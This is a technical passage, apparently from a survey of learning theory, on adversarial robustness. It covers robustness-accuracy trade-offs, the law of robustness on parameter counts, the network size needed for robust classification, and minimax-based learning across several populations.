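With p = 40,000 and a weight of 1 on every feature, the sum has a mean of 800y and a standard deviation of 200, so its sign is right 99.997% of the time. Random noise does little harm. If each feature receives an independent random shift of up to 1/2 in either direction, the shifts mostly cancel, the standard deviation rises only to 208, and accuracy stays above 99.99%. An adversary with the same limit per feature can shift them all in the harmful direction, which moves the sum by 20,000. Even a limit of 0.03 per feature lets the adversary move the sum by 1,200, enough to make the classifier wrong about 98%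 of the time.

Other weights cannot solve the problem. Call the sum multiplied by y the margin, which is positive when the classifier is right. If the adversary can change each feature by up to ρ, it can lower the margin by ρ times the total size of the weights. The average margin is at most 0.02 times that total, since 0.51 − 0.49 = 0.02. When ρ exceeds 0.02, the classifier is right only if the features happen to agree with the label far more than usual. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of independent quantities, puts the chance of this at no more than exp(−(ρ − 0.02)²/2). At ρ = 1/2, every linear classifier therefore has a robust error of at least 11%, however many features there are. (Nakkiran gives the average as 0.01 instead of 0.02, a slip that affects only the constants.)

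A slightly more complex classifier, which rounds each feature to +1 or −1 before adding, is robust. A change of less than 1 cannot affect the rounding, so the robust error equals the plain sum's standard error of 0.003%. Rounding is not linear, so this classifier is outside the class of linear classifiers. The task is close to the distribution of Tsipras and colleagues, on which every classifier faces the trade-off. The trade-off is avoidable here because each feature takes only two values and the adversary cannot hide which value it originally had.

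Nakkiran also proves a trade-off among linear classifiers whose weights are all 0 or 1, which in effect select some features and let them vote:

robust error + (standard error)^γ ≥ 1, where γ = (ρ − 0.02)² / (2 ln(1/0.49)).

The proof compares two bounds for a vote of k features. By Hoeffding's inequality, robust accuracy is at most exp(−(ρ − 0.02)²k/2). Standard error is at least 0.49^k, the chance that all k features are wrong. The exponent γ is defined so that (0.49^k)^γ equals the bound on robust accuracy. Since standard error is at least 0.49^k, robust accuracy is at most (standard error)^γ.

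At ρ = 1/2, γ is about 0.16, and a classifier with a standard error of 1% can have a robust accuracy of at most 48%. The actual trade-off is much worse than this bound, because a vote usually goes wrong well before all its features do. A single feature gives 51% for both standard and robust accuracy. A vote of three features raises standard accuracy to 51.5% but lowers robust accuracy to 13.3%, since the adversary can make the vote wrong unless all three features are right. Reaching 99% standard accuracy takes about 13,500 features, and robust accuracy is then almost zero.

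### When the robust classifier has to do much more work

Rounding adds little complexity to a linear classifier, but in Nakkiran's other construction, a robust classifier has to be much more complex than an ordinary one. The input consists of a random string z of n bits and one extra number, ρ·g(z), where g is a function that assigns each string a label of 0 or 1. The correct label is g(z).

A classifier that reads the extra number is always right when there is no adversary. But an adversary with a budget of ρ can set that number to the same value for both labels, so the classifier has to compute g(z) from z. If g is a random function, it has no pattern to exploit, and computing it essentially requires a table of 2^n entries, or about 10^30 when n = 100. Any classifier that takes far fewer than 2^n steps has a robust error close to 50%. A classifier that recovers the bits of z by rounding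 and looks up g(z) in the full table has a robust error of zero. A more elaborate construction spreads the information in the extra number over many pairs of features, so that a simple classifier can also stay accurate under random noise.

Nakkiran acknowledges that functions this hard are unlikely to occur in nature, but notes that a function too hard for networks of a given size would have the same effect on those networks. Both constructions prove that a limited class can cause the whole trade-off. Only experiments can show whether photographs contain similar clues that are easy to read and easy to erase.

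### How far does robustness move the boundary if the class has no limits?

*On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training* (Morris, Murray and Stinson, 2026) studies the opposite extreme, in which a classifier may assign label 1 to any region of the input space. The best standard classifier assigns label 1 wherever it is the more likely label. The best robust classifier minimises robust error when the adversary can move inputs by up to ρ. Morris and colleagues compare the regions that the two classifiers label 1 by their Hausdorff distance, the farthest that any point in either region lies from the other region.

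They prove that within any bounded part of the input space, this distance is at most a constant times √ρ if the standard boundary has no infinitely sharp spikes, though it may have corners. If the boundary is smooth, with no corners and limited curvature, the distance is at most a constant times ρ. The two classifiers can disagree only on inputs within a comparable distance of the standard boundary. Morris and Murray's previous bound, in *Uniform Convergence of Adversarially Robust Classifiers* (2024), was of order ρ^(1/(p+2)), which hardly shrinks with ρ in high dimensions. For ρ = 0.01 and p = 10, ignoring constants, the old bound is 0.68, and the new ones are 0.1 with corners and 0.01 for a smooth boundary.

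√ρ and ρ differ because an adversary can push a correctly labelled input across the boundary only if the input is within ρ of it. For small ρ, the probability of such inputs is roughly proportional to ρ times the length of the boundary, with stretches through dense data counting for more. *The Geometry of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification* (2021) makes this precise by rewriting robust error as standard error plus a penalty on a weighted perimeter. The best robust classifier therefore makes some standard errors so that its boundary can be shorter.

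Suppose the standard boundary has a corner, and a classifier rounds it off at a distance r from the tip. This shortens the boundary by an amount proportional to r, which lowers the penalty in proportion to ρr. The classifier now mislabels an area proportional to r², but the frequencies of the two labels differ there only by an amount proportional to r, so the error rises in proportion to r³. The two effects balance when r is proportional to √ρ. For a circular boundary, shrinking the radius by r also lowers the penalty in proportion to ρr, but it changes the labels in a ring, so the error rises in proportion to r². The two effects then balance when r is proportional to ρ. Morris and colleagues use these two cases to argue that neither rate can be improved.

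Boundary length counts only where there are data, so a preference for short boundaries is consistent with the example of alternating points, where the robust zigzag is much longer than the line y = 0. The line passes within 0.1 of every site, while the zigzag stays about 0.51 away from all of them and incurs no penalty.

#### The assumptions behind the theorem

The theorem requires inputs to occur everywhere in the region, and their densities to be continuous and not change too abruptly near the boundary. The gap between the two labels' densities must also grow at least in proportion to the distance from the boundary. These conditions mean that both labels occur close to the boundary, so the classes overlap. The alternating points don't meet the conditions because no inputs occur between the sites. Classes of photographs wouldn't meet them either if they are as well separated as Yang and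 colleagues' measurements suggest.

The constant in the bound also matters, because in the smooth case it grows in proportion to the input dimension p. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 coordinates, so with ρ = 0.031 the product of p and ρ is about 95, while pixel values only range from 0 to 1. Unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01, the bound allows the robust boundary to be anywhere. The theorem describes what happens as perturbations become very small on a fixed distribution, and it does not quantify how much accuracy current image classifiers must lose.

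#### From distance to error rates

Moving the boundary a small distance from the best standard one usually lowers standard accuracy by even less, because the two labels are almost equally likely near that boundary. For example, suppose inputs are uniformly distributed between −0.5 and 0.5, and an input x has label 1 with probability 0.5 + x. The best standard boundary is at 0, with a standard error of 25%. Moving the boundary by a distance w adds w² to the standard error, which is one percentage point for w = 0.1 and a hundredth of a point for w = 0.01. By the same reasoning, moving a smooth boundary by an amount of order ρ lowers standard accuracy by an amount of order ρ².

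We cannot infer the robust error from how far the best boundary moves. In this example, symmetry keeps the best boundary at 0 against an adversary with a budget of 0.1, but the robust error is 36%.

#### The number of examples needed

Morris and colleagues extend the theorem to a learner that has m examples and chooses the labelling of them with the fewest robust errors. They also assume that each label occurs throughout a bounded region with a density above some positive minimum. The same bounds on distance then hold with high probability if m is at least of order ρ^(−Cp), where C is between 3/2 and 3 and does not depend on the dimension. The learner needs fewer examples when the standard boundary has corners, because the bound is then weaker.

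With C = 2, this is roughly the number of examples needed to put at least one in every ball of radius ρ². For ρ = 0.1, it comes to 10⁴ examples in 2 dimensions and 10²⁰ in 10 dimensions. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images in 3,072 dimensions.

The condition is sufficient for the theorem but may not be necessary. Morris and colleagues expect balls of radius ρ to be small enough in the smooth case, and they attribute the extra examples to a technical step in their proof. Even so, filling balls of radius 0.1 in 10 dimensions takes more than 10¹⁰ examples. A learner that can choose any labelling cannot apply what it learns in one region to another, so it needs examples everywhere along the boundary. Removing all limits on the class therefore eliminates the approximation gap but can leave an enormous estimation gap. Neural networks are far richer than linear classifiers, but their structure and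 training restrict them enough to learn from much smaller samples.

### Small and large networks under adversarial training

The best-known early evidence that network size matters comes from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017). They illustrate their reasoning with a drawing much like the alternating points, in which a straight line separates two sets of points but cuts through the squares around them. These squares are the perturbation sets, which have that shape because the adversary has a separate limit for each coordinate. They then trained networks of different sizes to test whether larger ones were more robust.

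"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" reports experiments on MNIST that started with a very small network and repeatedly doubled its size. The first network's two convolutional layers had 2 and 4 filters, which are small pattern detectors applied across the image. Under adversarial training with a strong attack, the smallest networks learned to give every image the same label, although the same networks were accurate after ordinary training. RERM over horizontal lines likewise gives all the alternating points the same label.

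On CIFAR-10, they compared a standard network with a version whose layers were ten times as wide. The attack worked in repeated small steps, with a limit of 8/255 per pixel value. Mądry and colleagues report these accuracies on test images:

| Network | Training | Standard accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Ordinary | 92.7% | 0.8% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 3.5% |
| Narrow | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
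| Wide | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

Adversarial training lowered standard accuracy by 13.3 points in the narrow network and 7.9 points in the wide one. The extra width mainly improved standard accuracy, while robust accuracy rose by only 2.1 points. These figures are old, and the leading models on RobustBench are now far more robust.

The training loss helps explain why robust accuracy rose so little. On attacked training images, the average loss fell from 1.11 for the narrow network to 0.022 for the wide one. A loss that low means the network assigns most images' correct labels a probability close to one, so the wide network had learned to withstand the attack on nearly all its training images. On test images, it withstood the same seven-step attack only half the time, and a longer attack of 20 steps reduced this to the 45.8% in the table. Lack of capacity cannot explain a failure that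 appears only on new images, so most of the wide network's remaining robust error was probably an estimation gap.

Widening the network without adversarial training added almost no robustness (3.5% in the table). *Towards Understanding Adversarial Examples Systematically* (2019) similarly found that adding filters to a small network brought no real robustness once the tests included the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for perturbations by a different optimisation method. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained wide network did better, with a robust accuracy of 46.8% when they used that attack's loss function in their own step-by-step search.

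*Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) examines a method in which a small "student" network learns robustness from a "teacher" network's answers. Smaller students could not learn some training images robustly, while larger models could under the same training procedure. The paper attributes this to robust features in those images that a small architecture cannot represent well. A confident teacher can then do harm, because the student fits accidental patterns in the training images instead.

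None of these experiments proves that the small networks' hypothesis classes lacked a robust classifier. One may exist that the training algorithm cannot find, a possibility Nakkiran raises about the gradient-based methods used to train networks. Mądry and colleagues' smallest MNIST networks could have collapsed for either reason. Larger networks can represent more functions, but they can also be easier to train, so an improvement with size does not show whether the smaller networks lacked a robust classifier or training failed to find it.

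## How many parameters does a smooth, robust fit need?

Theorems about network size cover every function that a network of a given size can represent, so unlike experimental results, they do not depend on which function training produces. Most of them measure robustness by how steeply the network's output can change with its input.

### Slope, margin and robustness

The Lipschitz constant of a function f is the smallest number L for which

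|f(x) − f(z)| ≤ L · (distance from x to z)

for every pair of inputs x and z. Suppose a classifier answers +1 where f is positive and −1 where f is negative. If L is 4 and f(x) is 0.8 at an input labelled +1, the adversary must move x by at least 0.2 to bring f down to zero. The size of f(x) is the margin, and no perturbation shorter than the margin divided by L can change the answer.

L affects robustness only relative to the margin, since multiplying f by 100 multiplies both by 100 without changing any classification. Training f to output the labels, +1 and −1, fixes the scale. A small L then guarantees robustness wherever f fits the label closely.

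Classes that lie far apart always permit a small L. Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, write down a suitable function for classes at least 2r apart:

f(x) = (distance to negative class − distance to positive class) / (sum of the two distances).

The function f equals +1 on the positive class and −1 on the negative class, and its Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r, where 2r is the smallest distance between the classes. Yang and colleagues measured a smallest distance of 0.212 between CIFAR-10 classes, which gives a Lipschitz constant of at most about 9.4. But computing f requires knowing where every possible member of each class lies, and a network with a limited number of parameters may be unable to reproduce f.

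### The law of robustness

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, prove a lower bound on L for functions with P adjustable parameters, such as the weights of a neural network. The learner has n training examples with p coordinates each, scaled so that a typical input has a length of about 1. Labels lie between −1 and 1 and are partly random. The noise level σ² is the average variance of the label once the input is known, and no function can have a mean squared error below σ² on new data. A function whose training error is below σ² has therefore fitted some of the noise. If its training error is at most σ² − ε, then with high probability

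L ≥ constant · (ε/σ) · √(np/P),

ignoring logarithmic factors. Distances here are straight-line distances.

Solving n equations usually takes n unknowns, so about n parameters are enough to fit n data points. At P = n, however, the lower bound on L is of order √p, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image. Keeping L at a constant size takes about np parameters, p times as many as fitting alone.

Bubeck and Sellke also describe a function that roughly matches the bound. It stores every training input and its label, which takes n(p + 1) numbers, and places a smooth bump around each input. The bump is as high as the label and falls to zero within a distance of 1. Random inputs of length 1 in a high-dimensional space are almost all about 1.4 apart, so each bump reaches zero before the next input, and the function fits every label with a modest slope. Projecting the inputs onto fewer dimensions saves parameters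 but brings the inputs closer together, and the slope then rises about as fast as the bound implies.

### Why a smooth function rarely fits noise

The proof relies on the fact that a smooth function of many random coordinates is almost constant. If an input has 3,072 coordinates and a length of about 1, one coordinate typically has a size of 0.018. A function that multiplies this coordinate by L needs an L of about 55 before its typical output reaches 1. Bubeck and Sellke assume that the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which extends this to every function with Lipschitz constant L:

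probability that f(x) is at least t from its mean ≤ 2 exp(−pt²/(2cL²)).

The constant c depends on the distribution and equals 1 for Gaussian inputs of typical length 1.

Suppose the labels of 50,000 such inputs are coin flips, +1 or −1, and consider one function with L = 10, chosen before anyone sees the data. Its mean is at least 1 away from one of the two labels, so to fit every example, the function must differ from its mean by at least 1 on the roughly 25,000 inputs with that label. Each of these deviations has probability at most 4.3 in ten million, so the chance that all of them happen is below 10^(−159,000).

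If a learner can choose from N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times the chance that a single one does (the union bound). A fit is therefore unlikely unless the class contains around 10^159,000 functions with L ≤ 10. If each of P parameters can take 1,000 values, the class has 1,000^P functions, so P must be at least about 53,000. For L = 1, the same calculation gives 5.6 million. Making the function ten times smoother takes about a hundred times as many parameters, which is why the law contains a square root.

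Real parameters can take infinitely many values, so the full proof rounds them to a fine grid, which weakens the bound by a logarithmic factor. The proof also covers functions that don't fit the data exactly. If the training error is below σ², the function's outputs must correlate with the noise in the labels, and the union bound limits how likely that is to happen by chance.

### What the law assumes

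Isoperimetry holds for Gaussian inputs, for inputs spread evenly over a sphere or a cube, and for some curved surfaces, where the dimension of the surface replaces p. The law also covers mixtures of such distributions. *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (Peter, 2026) relaxes the condition. A slower decay of the probabilities is enough if P is not too large compared with n. This extends the law to distributions such as the uniform distribution on any convex shape, but weakens the bound by a factor that grows with log p. The inputs may also form a Markov chain, in which each depends on the one before. Nobody has shown that photographs satisfy any of these conditions.

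The law requires label noise because without it, a class could contain only the smooth, correct function and fit any amount of data with no parameters. The number of parameters needed also depends on the amount of noise. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) cites an estimate that 3.3% of the labels in the most-cited datasets are wrong. If that share of ±1 labels is flipped at random, σ² is about 0.13, and a perfect fit with a constant L takes about 0.13np parameters rather than np, ignoring constants. As Bubeck and Sellke point out, the law does not apply if training stops before the error falls below the noise level.

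The parameters need a size limit because a single real number can encode any amount of information. For example, one parameter could specify a function's position in an enormous list of smooth functions. Bubeck and Sellke build a three-layer network that works this way, with one adjustable parameter and a very contrived activation function. However, Shmalo (2026), in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, proves the law without this limit, up to one logarithmic factor, for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear activations if the inputs are Gaussian or uniform on a sphere.

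The law also applies to a large network compressed into a small one. If only s of the P parameters are non-zero, s replaces P in the bound, which then depends only logarithmically on the size of the original network.

### Counting parameters for real images

CIFAR-10 has n = 50,000 training images of p = 3,072 values each, so np is about 150 million. That is the parameter count P for a slope L of about 1, but resisting changes of 8/255 per pixel value may not require so small a slope. Suppose pixel values typically lie 0.25 from their averages. Scaling the images to a typical length of 1 then shrinks the largest permitted perturbation to a length of about 0.13, so a slope of 8 is small enough if the margin is 1. Since P is proportional to 1/L², the count falls to about 2.4 million.

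The right value of p is also uncertain, because photographs fill only a small part of the space of possible pixel values. Bubeck and Sellke call their estimates "highly speculative". For the 60,000 MNIST digits, they assume an effective dimension between 15 and 150, which gives 10⁶ to 10⁷ parameters. The networks that Mądry and colleagues had trained to be robust had 2 × 10⁵ to 3 × 10⁶. For ImageNet's 14 million images, they divide the 200,000 values per image by about 100, which gives 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters. The robust ImageNet networks of 2021 had 10⁸ to 10⁹, so Bubeck and Sellke suggest that those networks may have been too small. But they also cite an estimate of about 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put the count at 5.6 × 10⁸, within the range of those networks.

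Constants add to the uncertainty. Peter gives a version of the theorem with explicit, unoptimised constants. With 50,000 examples and 95% confidence, it applies only if ε is at least 0.69, so the labels have to be mostly noise. Even when ε is 1 and P = n, its lower bound on L is at most 0.055. This rules nothing out, because any function that outputs +1 at one input of length 1 and −1 at another already has an L of at least 1. The coin-flip calculation gives a stronger bound because it requires a perfect fit. The law is more reliable for describing how the required size grows with n and p than for choosing the size of a network.

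Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a 2023 analysis by Bombari and colleagues in which random features, a simple type of model, stays non-robust by their measure however many parameters it has, while another type becomes robust at about np parameters.

### Bounds for any bounded distribution

Wu and colleagues drop isoperimetry and require only that the inputs lie within distance 1 of the centre of the space. Their lower bound on L is of order √(n/P), without the factor p. That factor cannot be kept because a distribution with 3,072 coordinates might vary along only one line, and a smooth function on a line need not be nearly constant. The weaker bound allows that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on some distributions. They find this consistent with practice, since a model with 10⁶ parameters can fit the CIFAR-10 training images robustly.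 A slope of 8 or an effective dimension of 20 would also explain that observation under the original law.

They also prove a bound that holds for any number of parameters when the dimension p is at least 3: L must be at least of order n^(1/p) for any fit below the noise level. As n grows, the bounded space fills up and neighbouring training inputs end up only about n^(−1/p) apart. A function that fits the different noise in their labels must therefore be steep. For 50,000 inputs in 10 dimensions, n^(1/p) is about 3. In 3,072 dimensions it is about 1.004, and n would need more than 900 digits for it to reach 2.

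Wu and colleagues call the growth with n a "curse of big data" and suggest that reducing the training set could sometimes improve robustness. Their theorem supports this only for a learner that fits the noise. A learner that averages over the noisy labels of neighbouring inputs can use the additional data without its fit becoming steeper.

### A version for classifiers

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so its Lipschitz constant is infinite. In *The Price of Robustness*, von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026) replace this constant with class stability, S(f), the average distance from an input to the nearest point that the classifier labels differently. When S(f) is higher, an adversary has to move an input farther, on average, to change its label.

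Their theorem concerns a finite class and uses P for the natural logarithm of the number of classifiers, which is roughly the number of parameters after rounding. Suppose P is at least n, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, and every classifier in the class has a positive error on new data. If a classifier's training error is lower than the smallest of these errors by ε, then with high probability S(f) is at most of order

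(1/ε) · √(P/(np)),

as long as p is large. With P = n, the average distance to the boundary is at most of order 1/√p, and a stability of constant size again requires about np parameters. This version needs two technical conditions, that the input space is connected and that the region labelled +1 includes its own boundary. Without them, von Berg and colleagues prove only that S(f) is at most of order P/(n√p). For CIFAR-10 that would allow a stable fit from about 2.8 million parameters instead of 150 million.

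Class stability, S(f), is an average, so it can hide many fragile inputs. If half of the inputs lie on the boundary and half are at a distance of 1 from it, S(f) is 0.5, yet the adversary can change half of the answers with tiny perturbations. Class stability also doesn't measure whether the answers are right. A second theorem covers infinite hypothesis classes with a stricter measure based on the margins between output scores. In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, both measures and test accuracy rose with network width.

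### From the training set to new data

All of these laws concern fitting the training set, and a smooth fit can be useless on new data. The function that stores every training example has no training error and a modest slope. But a new random input is also about 1.4 away from each stored one, so the function outputs 0 there regardless of the correct output. Bubeck and Sellke call the relationship between training error, L and robust error on new data "a fantastic open problem".

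One part of the link is simple. A perturbation of length at most ρ changes f by at most Lρ, and therefore

robust squared loss ≤ (√(squared loss) + Lρ)²,

where the robust loss is measured at the worst perturbation of each input. More, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Does Order Matter*, prove this for averages over the training set, and the same steps work for averages over new data. If the loss on new data is 0.04 and Lρ is 0.1, the robust loss on new data is at most 0.09. A small L thus turns accuracy on new data into robustness on new data, but it does not produce the accuracy.

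More and colleagues use the inequality to prove that a smooth function that fits noise has a gap between its robust training loss and its robust loss on new data. Suppose the noise level is 0.25, the training loss is 0.04 and Lρ is again 0.1. The robust training loss is then at most 0.09 and the robust loss on new data is at least 0.25, so the gap is at least 0.16. The fitted noise causes this gap, which would be at least 0.21 without an adversary.

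More and colleagues also study Rademacher complexity, which measures how well the functions in a class can match random signs. For the class of all functions with Lipschitz constant at most L, replacing the squared loss with its robust version at most doubles their bound on this complexity, and from this they recover Wu and colleagues' order of n^(1/p). They then restrict the class to functions whose robust loss on new data is small and obtain a lower bound on L that depends on ρ. For a fixed ρ, this bound levels off at order 1/ρ as n grows, and they conclude that the order of the bound changes at this finer scale. However, Wu and colleagues' bound covers the same functions and keeps growing with n, so the levelling-off comes from the method of proof and does not mean that these functions can be smoother.

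Much of the open problem remains unsolved. None of More and colleagues' bounds include the number of parameters, and they expect that including it would require a further assumption such as isoperimetry. They treat only squared loss, although work on robust classification usually uses other losses, and they report no experiments. They also do not prove that a network with np parameters, or any other number, will have low robust error on new data.

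### When robustness on new data needs an exponentially large network

Li and colleagues find that achieving low robust error on new data can require vastly more than np parameters. Their results concern ReLU networks, whose units output zero or their input, whichever is larger. If the classes are well separated, a network with about np parameters can classify n training examples robustly, ignoring logarithmic factors. They also prove that at least about √(np) parameters are necessary. For a training set the size of CIFAR-10, the requirement therefore lies somewhere between roughly 12,000 and 150 million parameters.

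For new data, they construct a harder version of the alternating points that defeat a straight line. They place a grid of sites on a flat surface through the middle of a p-dimensional cube, with neighbouring sites at least 2r apart. They then move each site a tiny distance above or below the surface, in any pattern, and label it by its side. The surface separates the classes perfectly, so a linear classifier can have zero error when there is no adversary, and a learner can find a good one from a number of examples proportional to p.

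The adversary can push every input back onto the surface and erase the difference in height, so a robust classifier must determine each site's label from its position in the grid. With r = 0.1, the grid has 5 positions along each of p − 1 directions, giving almost 10 million sites for p = 11 and about 10⁷⁰ for p = 101. If networks of a given size could robustly classify every pattern of labels, they could label the sites in every possible way, so their VC dimension would be at least the number of sites. The VC dimension of a ReLU network grows only polynomially with its number of parameters, so some patterns require a network whose size is exponential in p. A counting argument extends this to networks that fail on a small fraction of the sites.

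By the resulting theorem, a network needs at least on the order of (2r)^(−(p−1)/6) parameters to keep its robust error below a fixed positive constant, even if the adversary can perturb inputs by only a small fraction of r. The same holds for every type of model whose VC dimension grows polynomially with its number of parameters. Because the classes are well separated, the lowest possible robust error is zero, so the whole error is an approximation gap.

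For CIFAR-10, with a separation of 0.212 and 3,072 coordinates, the formula gives about 10³⁴⁵ parameters, ignoring constants. This figure applies to the worst case, where inputs are spread over the entire grid and the labels have no regularity that a network could exploit, much like the random function in Nakkiran's construction. Li and colleagues also prove that some well-separated classes require exponentially large networks even for standard accuracy. Ordinary networks classify photographs well, so photographs must have structure that those worst cases lack, and some of it may help with robustness too.

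#### Data with few underlying dimensions

One such structure is low dimension. Li and colleagues cite work that reduces the 784 pixel values of an MNIST digit to about 10 numbers. They prove that if all inputs lie on a sufficiently regular k-dimensional surface, a network whose size is exponential in roughly k log p, instead of p, can have zero robust error. This result assumes that the adversary keeps each perturbed input on the surface, but an adversary who changes pixel values freely can move inputs off it.

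They also prove that some classes on such surfaces require networks whose size grows exponentially with k. The lower bound is of order (2r√(p/k))^(−k/2), which is restrictive only if the classes are close together. For k = 10 and the MNIST separation of 0.737, the bound is below one parameter, so it does not rule out small robust networks for digits, but the theory does not prove that they exist either.

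Li and colleagues conjecture that robust accuracy drops on test images because of limited expressive power rather than a flaw in current algorithms. Their theorem suggests that an approximation gap, rather than an estimation gap, could explain why Mądry and colleagues' wide network was far less robust on test images than on training images. The network may have been large enough to be robust on the 50,000 training images but too small to be robust on the whole distribution. Adding training data without enlarging the network could distinguish the two explanations. Robust error on test images should fall if the problem is estimation, whereas robust error on the training images should rise if the problem is approximation.

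## Why does mixing hypotheses help when the adversary chooses among populations?

An improper learner can mix the members of its hypothesis class, either by choosing among them at random or by letting them vote. This helps when different members fail on different populations, because whichever population the adversary picks, only some of the members fail on it.

### Two hypotheses and two populations

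Suppose everyone in population A has input 0, everyone in population B has input 1, and the correct label is always 1. Hypothesis h_A outputs 1 only at input 0, and h_B outputs 1 only at input 1. Each is always right on one population and always wrong on the other. An adversary who picks the population after seeing the learner's choice can therefore force an error of 100% whichever hypothesis the learner chooses.

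If the learner tosses a fair coin for each input to decide which hypothesis to use, its expected error is 50% on both populations. No other mixture has a lower worst-case error, because a learner that uses h_A with probability q has an expected error of 1 − q on A and q on B, and the larger of these is at least 50%. The 50% figure holds even if the adversary knows q, provided it doesn't know how the tosses land. If the learner tosses the coin only once and keeps the chosen hypothesis, an adversary who finds out which one it is can again cause an error of 100%.

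The coin removes the adversary's advantage of moving second. Suppose the adversary had to commit to a mixture of populations first, say 70% A and 30% B. The learner would then choose h_A and have an error of 30%. The adversary's best mixture is half and half, which gives both hypotheses an error of 50%. Tossing a coin also gives an error of 50%, so the learner does as well as if it had seen the adversary's best mixture in advance.

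John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds in general for finite games in which one player's loss is the other's gain. For populations D_1, …, D_k, his minimax theorem gives

min over p of max over i of err(p; D_i) = max over w of min over h of err(h; D_w).

On the left, p is a probability distribution over hypotheses, and err(p; D_i) is the expected error on D_i of a hypothesis drawn from p. On the right, D_w is a mixture that contains each population D_i in proportion w_i.

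A geometric argument proves the theorem for any number of populations. Each hypothesis is a point whose coordinates are its errors on the k populations, and mixtures fill in the space between these points. Let v be the lowest worst-case error of any mixture. Then no mixture lies in the region where every coordinate is below v. This region and the set of mixtures are both convex, meaning that each contains the line segment between any two of its points, so a flat boundary separates them. The tilt of this boundary determines weights w under which every hypothesis has an average error of at least v. In the example, the points are (0, 1) and (1, 0), v is 1/2, and the boundary is the line where the two errors sum to 1, so the weights are equal.

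Having the option to mix never hurts the learner, because a single hypothesis is a special case of a mixture, but it doesn't always help. In the earlier fairness example, the classifier that was better for the worst-off group erred on 8% of each group. Mixing in the other classifier, which erred on 30% of the small group, would raise that group's error.

The minimax theorem can fail when both players have infinitely many options. If each player names a whole number and the larger number wins, the player who moves second can make winning almost certain, however the other randomises. For games with win-or-lose outcomes and finite VC dimension, *Online Learning with Simple Predictors and a Combinatorial Characterization of Minimax* (2021) proves that the theorem holds unless the game contains an infinite pattern of this kind. The theorem holds here because an adversary with k populations has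 finitely many options.

### From mixtures to majority votes

Boosting combines many weak classifiers into an accurate one, and the minimax theorem explains why this is possible. *Online Learning* (2019) presents boosting as a game in which the adversary puts weights on the m training examples and the learner picks a hypothesis. Suppose that for every weighting, some hypothesis has a weighted error of at most 1/2 − γ, where γ is a positive constant. The theorem then guarantees that a single mixture of hypotheses misclassifies each example with probability at most 1/2 − γ. For each example, the hypotheses that label it correctly hold more than half of the mixture's weight, so a weighted majority vote labels every example correctly.

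This explains why the vote of three hypotheses in the opening section was right on all three inputs. Any weighting gives some input a weight of at most 1/3, and the hypothesis that is wrong only on that input has a weighted error of at most 1/3, so γ is 1/6.

The vote doesn't need many members. If the learner draws T hypotheses from the mixture, the chance that their vote is wrong on a given example is at most exp(−2γ²T), by Hoeffding's inequality. With 50,000 examples and γ = 0.1, 550 draws bring the expected number of misclassified examples below 1, so some vote of 550 hypotheses makes no errors on them.

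A coin toss has an error of 1/2, so each hypothesis only has to be slightly better than guessing. *Of Dice and Games* (2024) extends the theory to cases where some mistakes are worse than others. The threshold is then the value of another game, whose solution is the best strategy for guessing without looking at the input. But requiring some hypothesis to beat guessing under every weighting is a strong condition. If the same input appears twice with different labels, the adversary can put half the weight on each copy, and every hypothesis then has an error of 1/2.

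Learners that vote to resist perturbed inputs rely on the same argument. With separate populations, the mixture itself is often enough and can greatly reduce the number of examples needed.

### How many examples do k populations take?

In multi-distribution learning, a learner can draw examples from any of k unknown populations. It must find a classifier, possibly randomised, whose expected error on its worst population is within ε of the best that a single member of H can achieve. The sample complexity is the total number of examples needed across all populations.

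A learner that studies each of the k populations separately needs on the order of d_VC/ε² examples from each, or d_VC·k/ε² in total. In 2022, Nika Haghtalab, Michael Jordan and Eric Zhao introduced this general version of the problem and proved that any learner needs at least about (d_VC + k)/ε² examples. Awasthi, Haghtalab and Zhao (2023), in *Open Problem*, asked whether any algorithm could match this bound. Zhang and colleagues showed that one can, up to logarithmic factors. The table compares the upper bounds for d_VC = 100, k = 20 and ε = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms.

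| Method | Order of the number of examples | In this example |
|---|---|---|
| Learning each population separately | d_VC·k/ε² | 800,000 |
| Haghtalab, Jordan and Zhao | (d_VC + k)/ε² + d_VC·k/ε | 88,000 |
| Awasthi and colleagues | d_VC/ε⁴ + k/ε² | 16 million |
| Zhang and colleagues | (d_VC + k)/ε² | 48,000 |

With the ignored constants included, the algorithm would draw more than ten trillion examples in this case under the settings in Zhang and colleagues' proof. The bound is useful for showing how the requirement grows. Doubling the number of populations from 20 to 40 raises the estimate of 48,000 to 56,000, but the one of 800,000 to 1.6 million.

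The saving also requires the learner to decide during training which population to sample next. If the data set is fixed in advance, the learner needs on the order of d_VC·k/ε² examples, as Awasthi and colleagues point out. Any of the populations might turn out to be the difficult one, so the data set must contain enough examples of each.

When an adversary controls where new examples come from, whether a class is learnable depends on both the class and the distributions the adversary may choose. *Distributionally-Constrained Adversaries in Online Learning* (Blanchard and Kpotufe, 2025) studies a learner that predicts labels one at a time while the adversary picks a distribution for each new input from a fixed set. If the set contains every distribution, the learner cannot learn even thresholds on a line, because the adversary can keep placing inputs in the gap where the label is still uncertain.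 Any class of finite VC dimension becomes learnable if every distribution in the set must spread its probability widely enough.

### Reweighting the populations and reusing the data

Zhang and colleagues' algorithm plays the game for T rounds, starting with equal weight on each population. In each round, the learner selects the hypothesis with the lowest error on the weighted mixture of populations. The algorithm then estimates this hypothesis's error r on each population and multiplies that population's weight by exp(s·r), where s is a small step size. Populations on which the learner does badly therefore count more in the next round. After the last round, the algorithm outputs a random choice among the T selected hypotheses.

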